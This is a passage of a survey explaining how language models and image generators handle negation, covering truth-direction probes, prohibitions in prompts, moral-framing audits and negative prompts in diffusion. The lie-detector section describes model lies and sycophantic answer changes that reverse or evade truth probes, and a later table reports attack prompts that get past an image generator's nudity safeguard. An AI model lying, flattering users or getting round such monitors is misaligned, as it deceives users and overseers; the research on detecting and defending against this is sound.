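*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) applied the two-by-two design to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. At layer 14, the cosine between *t*_A and *t*_N was −0.415, close to the −0.385 in the invented example. A probe along *t*_A had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but only 0.079 on negated ones. A probe along *t*_G had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated facts.

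Vicidomini then took pairs of true and false statements, some affirmative and some negated, and calculated the direction along which the pairs differed most. The calculation did not use information about which statements contained "not". That direction had a cosine of 0.959 with *t*_P and 0.157 with *t*_G. This fits the negative cosine between *t*_A and *t*_N, which shows that *t*_P was longer than *t*_G at layer 14. A researcher who used the strongest direction in this model as a truth detector would get negated statements wrong, although the same approach worked in Llama 2.

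Vicidomini also found that a single direction loses information even when every statement is affirmative. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the single direction had an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a probe on the whole activation. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the figures were 0.638 and 0.841. Vicidomini attributes the larger gap partly to facts the model does not know and partly to truth directions that vary between kinds of fact.

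### Does the model multiply polarities?

Marks and Tegmark's intervention showed that adding a truth direction can change whether a model labels a statement true or false, but it did not show how the model combines "not" with the rest of a sentence. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) ran a causal test on a different task, in which the model labels a claim true, false or unknown given an assumption. If the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA", then "John visited PlaceA" is false, "John did not visit PlaceA" is true, and "John visited PlaceB" is unknown.

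Their hypothesis is that the model computes

*r* = *m* × *p*ᵢ × *p*_c

where *p*ᵢ and *p*_c are the polarities of the assumption and the claim, +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The matching term *m* is 1 if both describe the same event and 0 otherwise. An *r* of 1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown. The product *p*ᵢ × *p*_c is the relative polarity. Two negations cancel, as two minus signs do in arithmetic.

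Doan and colleagues replaced part of the activation for one prompt with the same part from another, then checked whether the answer changed as the formula predicts. Each part was a set of 64 directions chosen by training. When they swapped the part for relative polarity at the end of the claim, the answers matched the prediction in at least 99.9% of cases in Qwen3-8B and 99.8% in Phi-4 Mini on every check. When they swapped the parts for the separate polarities of the assumption and the claim, the answers matched in 68% to 88% of cases. At the position where Qwen3-8B gives its answer, the match rate was only 13% to 15% for the separate polarities but still 99.3% for relative polarity. The separate polarities seem to matter mainly until the model has combined them.

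However, relative polarity is the same as the answer whenever the events match, so the swapped part may simply represent the decision "true" or "false". The swap also didn't work as predicted when that part came from a prompt about two different events. If both prompts had the same relative polarity, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. The model may not compute relative polarity for unrelated events, since the task doesn't require it. Doan and colleagues tried seven models, of which only three were more than 85% accurate on all the preliminary tests, and traced the computation in two of those three, so weaker models may work differently.

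All three recent studies suggest that a model still represents the original claim when "not" is added. The activations represent the truth of the unnegated claim or the polarities of the sentences, and the model combines these into a separate signal for the final verdict. This is inconsistent with negation flipping the sign of the whole activation. Schouten and Bloem and Vicidomini used facts from training, whereas Doan and colleagues used invented events described in the prompt, so the studies don't show that one mechanism handles both tasks.

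### Lie detectors and rephrased lies

A detector along *t*_A would catch the lie "Paris is in Australia" but accept "Paris is not in France". The usual remedy is to train on all four forms and use *t*_G. According to the summary of *Truth is Universal*, a detector built this way was 94% accurate on simple statements. It was 95% accurate on 52 realistic scenarios in which the model itself lied, compared with 79% for an ordinary logistic regression probe. An abstract by Bürger and colleagues on the conference website gives 82% for realistic lies, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

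*Social Priors* (2026) fitted *t*_G on Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, and got an AUC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements. The same direction had a median AUC of 0.96 across 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. But with a threshold strict enough to limit false positives to 1%, it typically found only half of the statements it should have found. This would be a serious weakness in a detector that monitors millions of messages, where even a 1% false positive rate produces many false alarms.

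A probe can have high overall accuracy even if it mislabels most negated statements. For example, if a probe correctly classifies 98% of affirmative statements but only 8% of negated ones, and one test statement in twenty is negated, its overall accuracy is 93.5%. Developers therefore need to report results for affirmative and negated statements separately, and to check several layers.

They also need to test other ways of saying "not". Doan and colleagues got encouraging results. The directions they found using "did not" also worked for "never", "it is not the case that" and "failed to", with at least 98.3% of answers changing as predicted. On a selection of more natural sentences, the swaps had the intended effect on the choice between true and false in 84% to 95% of cases. But their formula does not cover sentences such as "No one visited PlaceA", which makes "John visited PlaceA" false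 even though the two sentences have different subjects.

Rephrasing can also change the format of a text. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that truth directions carried over well between short conversations that ended with a lie but poorly to longer ones. Poulis and colleagues found that merely instructing a model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the truth direction.

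Probes can also reverse without negation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a Llama model with 70 billion weights was told to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user expected false statements. A probe trained on these examples had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance. The user's expectation seems to have the same effect as "not" in the city datasets, because it agrees with truth in one setting and conflicts with it in the other. Probes trained on ordinary facts were also close to chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, when the model changed its original answer, right or wrong, to agree with the user. Training on all the settings together restored good performance, but developers need examples of each kind of reversal in advance.

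## Why can telling a model not to do something backfire?

Many of the rules developers write for chatbots are prohibitions, such as "do not give medical advice". To obey one, a model has to use "not" to control its own output, which is a different task from judging whether a negated statement is true. A prohibition also has to name or describe what it forbids, and naming a topic in the prompt can make a model more likely to bring it up, even if the prompt says to avoid it. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) calls this the pink elephant problem.

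### Forbidding a single word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chatbot with seven billion weights, uses a forbidden word. Each of the 2,500 prompts had one natural one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana first measured *P*₀, the probability that the model would give this word without any instruction against it, then added an instruction not to use the word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt (40,000 in all).

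The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when *P*₀ was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. Rana fitted this curve to the results:

probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76*P*₀), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

If *P*₀ is 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and the predicted violation rate is about 6%. If *P*₀ is 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the rate is about 39%. The curve describes averages, and prompts with the same *P*₀ varied widely.

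Forbidding a word helps when the model is likely to use it. A word that would have appeared about 90% of the time appears 39% of the time when forbidden, and across all of Rana's prompts with *P*₀ of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of about 0.56. For prompts with *P*₀ below 0.2, the average change was close to zero, because large increases in a few prompts offset small reductions in most. In 62 of these 1,004 prompts, the model's preferred answer contained the forbidden word, and there the instruction had raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. Forbidding a word that the model probably wouldn't have used therefore has little benefit and sometimes leads the model to use it.

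The test is harsh because the forbidden word is often the only correct answer, so the model must either break the rule or answer badly. Some violations may result from that conflict more than from any difficulty understanding "not".

### A contest in the last six layers

Rana used the logit lens to track the forbidden word's probability through the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. It stayed near zero until layer 22. For prompts with a high *P*₀, the probability without the prohibition changed across layers in almost the same way whether the model later obeyed or failed, ending at 0.93 and 0.94 respectively. With the prohibition, the final probability fell to 0.22 when the model obeyed but only to 0.86 when it failed.

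In these last layers, the feed-forward networks (each layer's neurons) raise the forbidden word's score, and attention lowers it slightly. At layer 27, the neurons added 12.4 points in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 and 1.2. Most of the difference between failures and successes therefore comes from how much the prohibition reduces the neurons' contribution. Attention had the opposite effect in the late shortcut heads described earlier, where it raised the associated word's score.

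To test whether the late layers cause the outcome, Rana copied their activations from the run without the prohibition into the run with it. When the model had obeyed, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38, so the late activations had been suppressing the word. When the model had failed, the same change lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the prohibition had made the word more likely. But the test used 250 prompts spread evenly over the range of *P*₀, whereas 70% of all failures had a *P*₀ of at least 0.8. It therefore overrepresents low-*P*₀ prompts, where naming the word most often backfires.

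The prohibition raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough, and in the rest it made little difference. Most failures in this model therefore come from a prohibition that is too weak, much as Yoon and colleagues found for negated questions. Rana also found that the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it did so in 93% of successes too, so this cannot explain why the model fails.

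### White bears and language models

Researchers often compare these failures to the finding that trying not to think of a white bear brings the bear to mind. The psychologist Daniel Wegner explained this with two mental processes. One deliberately searches for other things to think about, while the other automatically checks for the forbidden thought, which makes that thought more likely to come to mind.

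The evidence that people think about something more when they try not to is weaker than popular accounts suggest. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, combined 31 studies and found that the thought came back more often after people stopped suppressing it, which psychologists call rebound. During suppression, it became more frequent only if people also had a distraction or a second task. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, points out that the rebound in this analysis was no longer statistically significant after a correction for bias in small studies.

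Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for rebound in nine open models. They gave each model a topic, told it not to use a particular word, and then added up to 1,024 tokens of filler text. In most models, the forbidden word was more probable soon after the prohibition than after the longest fillers, and the effect was strongest when the filler was about the same topic. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no effect.

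This comparison does not isolate the effect of forbidding the word, because any word may be more likely to appear again soon after its first use in a text. In the white bear experiments, the control group also hears about the bear, because its members must report each time they think of it. An equivalent test for a model would compare "do not mention the bear" with a prompt that mentions the bear without forbidding it.

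In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama 3.1 prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone, with a request to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. The model named the concept in 10% of outputs when given the prompt alone, 48% when asked to include the concept, and none when told not to mention it. They excluded outputs that broke the rule from their analyses of suppression, which may partly account for the zero.

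They also trained probes to detect each concept in the model's activations. The probes' scores were highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when it forbade the concept, and much lower when the concept was absent. The strongest version of Wegner's theory predicts the highest score for the forbidden concept, which they did not consistently find. A forbidden word is easy to detect partly because it is in the prompt, but the scores also rose when the prompt described the concept without naming it, as in "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The outputs moved only slightly towards forbidden concepts. When the prompt forbade mentioning self-harm, for example, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning, which many developers would welcome.

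A model is like a person in that both need some representation of a thing to avoid it. The analogy fails for rebound, which people experience after they stop trying to avoid the thing. A model doesn't make a comparable effort and then stop, and the prohibition normally stays in its context while it writes.

Giving a model something else to do can weaken the influence of an idea it was told to avoid. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies models that write reasoning for an answer they already have. It argues that telling them not to reveal the answer keeps their reasoning anchored to it, and that giving them a structural plan to follow reduces this anchoring.

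### Prohibitions in the game of Taboo

Prohibitions work better when the model has other ways to complete the task. In the game of Taboo, a player describes a word without using five related words listed on a card. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on 194 Italian cards. Without the forbidden list, 25% to 34% of descriptions happened to follow the rules. With the list in the prompt, the figure rose to 91% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-OSS-20B reached 72% when it answered directly and 97% when it could reason first. Its remaining errors after reasoning were all words related to the forbidden ones, such as different forms of the same root.

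Candussio and colleagues also tried two methods that do not depend on the model following instructions. Blocking the forbidden tokens as Gemma wrote raised compliance to 96–99%. They also pushed Gemma's activations away from sparse autoencoder features for the forbidden words, without naming the words in the prompt. This achieved only 56% compliance, much less than telling Gemma what to avoid.

### "He should not rob the store"

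Two audits of moral judgements seem to show a more alarming failure. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) presented 14 dilemmas to 23 models. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter but could easily rob a store. The model has to agree or disagree with a proposed decision, such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". They used four forms of each proposal, asked each model for about 30 answers to each form, and collected 39,975 usable decisions.

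Disagreement with "should not" counted as endorsement of the action. By this measure, small open models endorsed the action 29% of the time when the proposal used "should" and 80% when it used "should not". The figure reached 97% for the form "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". These averages are the basis for the claim that some models endorse an action in 80% to 97% of cases when asked whether it should not be done.

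The 97% figure is poor evidence about negation, because a model that disagrees with that sentence may simply want the daughter saved. The 80% figure is easier to interpret after converting it back into rates of agreement:

| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 29% | 20% | 49% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 60% | 85% |
| Chinese commercial models | 31% | 73% | 104% |

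If a model always agrees with exactly one of the two proposals, its agreement rates add up to 100%. A habit of agreeing with whatever the prompt proposes would push the sum higher. The small open models are far below 100% because they usually disagreed with both proposals, so a habit of agreeing is not their problem.

*Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) uses "negation blindness" for cases where a model can answer a positive question but ignores the "not" in the negated one. This could explain the open models' answers, if they overlook the "not" and respond to "rob the store" with disapproval. But a model that tends to disagree with any proposal would produce the same pattern. The sum can also hide blindness, because a model that ignored "not" and agreed with each proposal half the time would score a perfect 100%.

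*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a companion audit of 16 models, had two people read 198 of the answers in full. Of the 102 answers that the scoring method counted as endorsements, 39 did not support the action, and 25 of those opposed it. After adjusting the human labels for how the sample was chosen, support for the action across all models was 34% for "should" proposals and 26% for simple "should not" proposals. Forbidding the robbery therefore did not generally make models favour it. The models' verdicts were unreliable, however, and software that reads only "agree" or "disagree" would act on the wrong answer.

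The gap between open and commercial models is also hard to interpret. In the larger audit, Elkins and Chun measured the difference between each model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four forms of a proposal. The difference averaged 0.81 for open models and 0.36 for commercial ones. They attribute this gap to how much companies invest in alignment training, but the open models were all small, so size could explain some or all of it. Commercial models were not all stable either. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the version that does not, but reasoning helped other models less.

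### When the rules define "not"

The best recent models can apply "not" precisely if the prompt defines it. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested this with sets of rules whose conclusions depend on how negation is interpreted. Suppose that Ann is on call if Ben is not, and Ben is on call if Ann is not. Either could be on call. Under one reading, a claim is accepted if it is true in at least one consistent outcome, so "Ann is on call" is accepted. Under a stricter reading, it must be true in every outcome, so it is not accepted. Under a third, it is undefined. Under the fourth, a claim is false if every attempt to prove it fails, but here the attempt loops forever.

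GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 correctly answered all 480 prompts that named a reading. OpenAI's older o4-mini had trouble only with the reading that allows "undefined", where it scored 81%. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion weights scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading.

Bao and colleagues also used a program to compare the models' written reasoning with the correct intermediate steps. The program could check 262 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and found no contradictions. Among the open models' correct answers that it could check, 14% to 39% contained reasoning that contradicted the correct steps. Reordering the rules changed the open models' answers in more than half of cases, but almost never changed those of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.

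These puzzles were artificial and all the same size. Claude Sonnet 5 often failed much simpler questions from Yoon and colleagues, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model that can apply a precise definition of "not" may still mishandle the word in a short, odd question.

### Implications for written safety rules

More capable models, and models that reason before answering, are much better at avoiding named words and applying stated rules. But these studies don't show how reliably the best models obey a prohibition when they have a strong tendency to break it. Rana tested one small model, the ethical audits tested models' opinions about other people's actions, and Bao and colleagues tested logic. A model that correctly explains what "do not delete the user's files" means could still delete them during a long task.

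Rana's results suggest that developers should test each rule on requests where the model would otherwise be likely to break it. A test made up mostly of other requests will make the rule look more reliable than it is. Developers can also tell the model what to do instead, and avoid naming forbidden things that the model is unlikely to produce anyway.

Even 97% compliance means about 30 violations per 1,000 cases. If the rule forbids particular words, software can block them, as it did in the Taboo study. A rule against helping someone build a weapon is harder to enforce this way, because a harmful answer doesn't have to contain any particular word. Enforcing that rule requires a separate check on the meaning of the output.

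## How does a negative prompt work in an image generator?

Text-to-image generators also have trouble with "no", partly because several of them use CLIP's text encoder. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt for a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache". Stable Diffusion, a popular open generator, almost always draws him with one. Many generators therefore accept a second text, the negative prompt, which names what the picture should leave out. Here the user would enter "a mustache", and the generator would subtract the influence of that text, so it would not have to interpret the word "without".

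### Diffusion and guidance

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to images, and a network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new picture, the generator starts with pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step, often over 20 to 50 steps.

The score is the direction in which log *p*(*x*) rises fastest, where *p*(*x*) is the probability density of an image *x*. The predicted noise is proportional to the score with its sign reversed, so removing noise moves the picture towards more probable images, which resemble the training data.

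A prompt has only a weak effect on this process by itself. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2021, strengthens it. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt, ε₊, and one with an empty prompt, ε₀. The generator then uses

ε = ε₀ + γ(ε₊ − ε₀)

where γ is the guidance scale. When γ is 1, this is simply the prediction with the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. The formula has the same form as the one that produced anti-faces in StyleGAN, with the empty prompt in place of the average face, but a diffusion model applies it again at every step. In terms of probability, it aims for images in proportion to *p*(*x*) *p*(*c*|*x*)^γ, where *p*(*c*|*x*) is the probability that image *x* fits the prompt *c*. A higher γ makes pictures match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety.

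Users later found that they could put a negative prompt where the empty one had been. If ε₋ is the prediction for the negative prompt, the formula becomes

ε = ε₋ + γ(ε₊ − ε₋)

Other implementations keep the empty prompt and add the negative prompt as a third term, which gives ε₀ + γ(ε₊ − ε₋). With γ = 7, the first version equals 7ε₊ − 6ε₋ and the second equals ε₀ + 7ε₊ − 7ε₋. The two are similar in practice, and both exaggerate whatever distinguishes the prompt from the negative prompt.

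### Three ways to ask for no elephant

A user who wants a garden without an elephant could write "a garden with no elephant" as the prompt. The generator then moves the image towards its representation of the whole phrase, which includes the word "elephant". Whether it leaves out the elephant depends on how well the network handles "no".

The user could instead write "a garden" as the prompt and "elephant" as the negative prompt. This moves the picture towards gardens and away from elephants. The negative prompt should not contain "no", because the formula already includes the minus sign.

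Some generators also allow a third request, in which the whole prompt is "elephant" with a negative weight −*w* and there is nothing positive to aim at:

ε = ε₀ − *w*(ε₋ − ε₀)

This kind of request led to Loab, a recurring figure discussed later. As Koulischer and colleagues point out, its target is *p*(*x*)/*p*(*c*|*x*)^*w*, which differs from "any picture without an elephant". Suppose neither of two pictures contains an elephant, but one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of fitting "elephant" and the other has a one-in-a-million chance. With *w* = 5, the formula favours the second by a factor of 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵. It therefore favours whatever is least like an elephant, much as negating the unicorn emoji's vector returned the items least similar to a unicorn.

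### Why the push has no stopping place

To see where such a target lies, suppose that each image is a single number. Let all images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and let images of the concept follow N(1, 1). The score of a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *v* is (*m* − *x*)/*v*, so it is −*x* for all images and 1 − *x* for the concept. The difference is 1 everywhere. A negative weight *w* therefore adds the same push, −*w*, wherever the image is:

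−*x* − *w*(1) = −(*x* + *w*)

This is the score of N(−*w*, 1). With *w* = 5, the centre of the target is five standard deviations from the mean of the data, and fewer than one image in three million lies that far out in that direction.

Attraction would overshoot just as far in this example, to N(5, 1). The two differ when the concept is less varied than images in general, as pictures of elephants are. If the concept follows N(1, 0.25), its score is 4(1 − *x*), and the combined score is

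−*x* − *w*[4(1 − *x*) + *x*] = −(1 − 3*w*)*x* − 4*w*

For *w* below 1/3, this belongs to a normal distribution with mean −4*w*/(1 − 3*w*). At 1/3 the force pulling images back towards the data disappears, and above 1/3 the push away grows with distance. In both cases the target density has an infinite total, so it can't be rescaled into a probability distribution. Attraction to the same concept gives a mean of 4*w*/(1 + 3*w*), which stays below 4/3 however large *w* becomes.

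| Weight *w* | Mean when repelled by N(1, 1) | Mean when repelled by N(1, 0.25) | Mean when attracted to N(1, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.57 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −12 | 0.63 |
| 1 | −1 | none | 1 |
| 5 | −5 | none | 1.25 |

Adding an ordinary prompt only partly helps. If images that fit the prompt follow N(0, 0.25), images that fit the negative prompt follow N(1, 0.25), and the guidance scale is 5, the first of the two formulas for negative prompts gives N(−4, 0.25). This is a proper distribution, but it is far from the images that fit the prompt.

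Real generators only approximate these targets, because they apply the formulas to noisy images. Noise spreads out both distributions and makes them more alike. With *w* = 1 and a concept of N(1, 0.25), the push has a stopping point while the noise variance is above 0.5, so it runs away only in the last part of the process. A generator with perfect predictions and very small steps would produce images with a mean of about −2.4 and a standard deviation of 2, even though the target doesn't exist. With *w* = 5, the mean would be about −108. In practice, the network's predictions would become unreliable long before the mean got that far, because it never trained on such images.

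Koulischer and colleagues also warn that results in one or two dimensions may not carry over to real images, where negative prompts are often useful. Even ordinary guidance does not work quite as the probability formula suggests. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) found that, at the scales people use, guidance makes the network's predictions less accurate by the training measure but improves the pictures. It attributes the improvement to guidance restoring variance that the predictions lack. The Gaussian example therefore explains why strong repulsion is risky, but we can't use it to predict what a particular picture will look like.

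### Early and late negative prompts

The effect of a negative prompt also depends on when the generator applies it. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this in 30-step runs of Stable Diffusion 2, using attention maps, which show how strongly each part of a picture responds to each word. In a portrait of a woman, the word "glasses" matched her face within the first four steps when it was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The network processes the two prompts separately, so the negative prompt has no face to match until the ordinary prompt has produced a rough one.

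After that, both predictions contain a similar pattern in the same place, and subtraction cancels it, which Ban and colleagues call neutralization. In one successful case, the negative prompt matched the location of a potted plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed case, the match came only at step 8, when the object was almost complete and only its details could change.

Applying a negative prompt only in the first few steps can add the object it was meant to remove. When Ban and colleagues used "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps, glasses appeared in a portrait that would otherwise have had none. They argue that subtracting the outline of an object from a plain background leaves an outline, just as adding it does. The prediction for the ordinary prompt then shifts towards the object, as measurements on five pairs of prompts confirmed. The negative prompt cancels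 this shift for as long as it continues. If it stops after a few steps, the shift persists, because each prediction is very similar to the one before (their cosine similarity reached 0.995). However, Ban and colleagues showed only examples of the object appearing in the finished picture, so it is unclear how often this happens.

They recommend applying the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. In a test with 6,000 prompts and five pictures for each, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, judged that this removed the unwanted object 54% of the time, compared with 63% when the negative prompt was active throughout. (The caption of their results table swaps these two labels, but their reported ratio of 85% fits only this order.) The shorter schedule changed the rest of the picture less, and GPT-4V judged its picture to be closer to the original in 83% of comparisons.

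### Adjusting the push to the picture

A fixed schedule still applies the same push whether or not the unwanted object is appearing. Koulischer and colleagues' dynamic negative guidance instead aims for *p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*c*|*x*)), which removes pictures of the concept and leaves the rest almost as likely as before. Working out the score of this target gives a weight of

λ₀ *p*(*c*|*x*)/(1 − *p*(*c*|*x*))

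where λ₀ sets the overall strength. If the picture has a 1% chance of showing an elephant, the weight is about 0.01λ₀, and if the chance is 90%, it is 9λ₀. The push therefore fades once the picture is clearly of something else. To estimate the probability, the method checks at each step whether the prediction with the concept or the one without it fits the developing picture better.

Koulischer and colleagues tested this by removing one class at a time from a model that draws ten kinds of object. When they set both methods to produce very few pictures of the removed class, their dynamic method preserved the variety and quality of the other pictures better than a fixed negative weight did. They also tried both methods on Stable Diffusion with five prompts. For the prompt "English breakfast", both could remove the egg when the negative prompt was "an egg". When the negative prompt was unrelated,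 "the view of a skyline", the fixed weight still changed details such as a teacup, while the dynamic method left the picture almost unchanged. They did not measure how reliably either method removed objects from the Stable Diffusion pictures.

The probability is harder to estimate when the concepts overlap, as most text prompts do. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ContrastiveCFG*, found that dynamic guidance sometimes left the unwanted object in place because its weight stayed too low. Fixed weights had the opposite problem: in one example, the negative prompt "strawberries" removed every red fruit. ContrastiveCFG avoids estimating a probability. It uses the length *d* of the difference between the predictions with and without the concept, and multiplies the usual push by

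2e^(−τ*d*²)/(1 + e^(−τ*d*²))

where τ controls how quickly the push fades. An ordinary negative prompt pushes harder as *d* grows, which tends to happen when the picture is already unlike the concept. With τ = 1, ContrastiveCFG pushes with a strength of 0.54 when *d* is 1 but only 0.07 when *d* is 2.

Chang and colleagues tested ContrastiveCFG on 100 pairs of similar classes, such as two breeds of sled dog, asking for one and excluding the other. An ordinary negative prompt avoided the excluded class in nearly 100% of pictures but produced the requested class in only 50%. ContrastiveCFG avoided the excluded class in 99% and produced the requested one in 91%. The advantage was much smaller with text prompts. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, 81% of ContrastiveCFG's pictures met both requirements, as scored by a judging model, compared with 79% for an ordinary negative prompt.

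*Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) makes no correction until the evidence for the unwanted concept passes a threshold. The method checks whether the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the prediction for the unwanted concept or to the one for an empty prompt. It combines the result from the current step with results from earlier steps and an estimate of the finished picture. Above the threshold, it calculates the smallest correction that would bring the evidence back down, then usually enlarges it for safety.

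They tested whether the method could stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from producing nudity in response to prompts written to get past its safeguards. The last column shows how much each method changed the pictures for ordinary prompts, measured by a standard distance between two sets of images.

| Method | Unsafe pictures, P4D prompts | Unsafe pictures, MMA-Diff prompts | Change to ordinary pictures (FID) |
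|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85% | 95% | – |
| Fixed negative prompt | 34% | 45% | 52 |
| Dynamic negative guidance | 23% | 14% | 56 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 3% | 16% | 36 |

The method was less successful with violence, where 25% to 30% of attacks still worked. It also depends on the user naming the right concepts. Choi and colleagues caution that attackers who know about the defence might find a way around it. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also switch it off. Some researchers therefore use negative guidance to retrain the model itself, a method discussed later.

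### Reversing only part of a word's influence

All these methods depend on many small corrections, but some generators produce a picture in one to eight steps. Engineers make them by training a network to imitate a slower one, usually without guidance. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* that standard guidance makes such a generator blend the wanted and unwanted pictures. In a small test of FLUX.1-schnell with a single step, 44% of pictures lacked the unwanted feature without a negative prompt, but none lacked it with standard guidance. Their alternative subtracts the negative prompt's influence inside the network's attention layers, before the picture forms, and it removed the feature in 99% of cases.

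*VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) uses a more selective form of subtraction called value sign flip. In an attention layer, each word has a key, which determines which parts of the picture respond to it, and a value, which is what the word contributes to those parts. Value sign flip reverses the sign of the values for the negative prompt's words but leaves their keys unchanged. If the negative prompt is "wheels", the parts of the picture that resemble wheels still respond to the word, but its contribution is subtracted instead of added. Other parts respond weakly and change little.

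Guo and Du also tried flipping the sign of the whole text embedding, which had almost no effect. They suggest that the flip reverses the keys too, so the push goes to the parts of the picture that least resemble the unwanted object. Flipping the whole vector for "hot" has the same problem, because it also reverses the part that should stay the same.

Their benchmark, NegGenBench, consists of 200 difficult requests, such as a bicycle without wheels. A language model that accepts images judged the results:

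| Generator and method | Unwanted part missing | Rest of the prompt followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast generator, no negative prompt | 20% | 99% |
| Slower generator, standard guidance (28 steps) | 30% | 100% |
| Fast generator, Nguyen and colleagues' method | 38% | 97% |
| Fast generator, value sign flip (quality setting) | 42% | 98% |
| Fast generator, value sign flip (strong setting) | 55% | 87% |

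Nguyen and colleagues' method did far worse here than in their own test, probably because an essential part of an object is harder to remove. The strong setting of value sign flip removed the part more often than any other method in the table, but it also made the rest of the picture somewhat worse.

### How current generators handle "no X"

Guo and Du also tested Qwen-Image, an open generator from Alibaba, on the benchmark. It left out the unwanted part in 19% of pictures with a negative prompt and in 10% when the main prompt contained the negation. Two commercial systems did so more often, Google's Nano Banana in 50% of pictures and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 71%.

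Newer open generators still have trouble with negation in the main prompt. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup" on eleven generators, counting versions separately. A picture without a cup failed. Nine of the eleven did worse on the negated prompts. For colours, accuracy fell from 85% to 31%, although any colour except the one named would have been correct. In 41.5% of all the failed requirements in the benchmark, the picture showed what the prompt had ruled out.

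FLUX.2-dev was the best generator for positive prompts but not for negated ones. Replacing the text encoder of an old version of Stable Diffusion with a version of CLIP trained to handle negation raised its accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%. Improving the text encoder may therefore do little if the rest of the generator has not learned to use the information about negation.

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with about 916,000 pictures from six generators. Three other models estimated how clearly a concept appeared in each picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main result is the score with a positive prompt minus the score with a negated one. For example, if a lamp scores 0.64 for "a desk with a lamp" and 0.60 for "a desk without a lamp", the difference is 0.04. The average difference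 was at most 0.038 for the three open generators and about 0.09 for GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image (the model behind Nano Banana).

These low numbers are partly due to the measuring models, which gave uncertain results for many concepts even when the prompt was meant to produce them. The share of clear failures is easier to interpret. The concept appeared clearly despite the negation in 8% to 19% of cases, depending on the generator, and was only partly suppressed in another 9% to 25%.

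Gautam and colleagues found virtually no cases where the concept appeared with the negated prompt but not with the positive one. This doesn't rule out the pink elephant problem, because they didn't compare the negated prompt with one that left the concept out. Guo and Du say that asking for a scientist who is not wearing glasses can produce glasses more often than just asking for a scientist. In Gautam and colleagues' test, this would count as the concept appearing with both the negated and the positive prompt.

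Several recent generators have no separate negative prompt. Black Forest Labs' *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?* (June 2026) tells users to write "empty street, deserted scene" instead of "no people". The company's newer FLUX 3 Image has no negative prompt either, and the company advises users to describe in detail what should fill the space. This avoids naming the unwanted thing, but it doesn't help users who have no particular replacement in mind.

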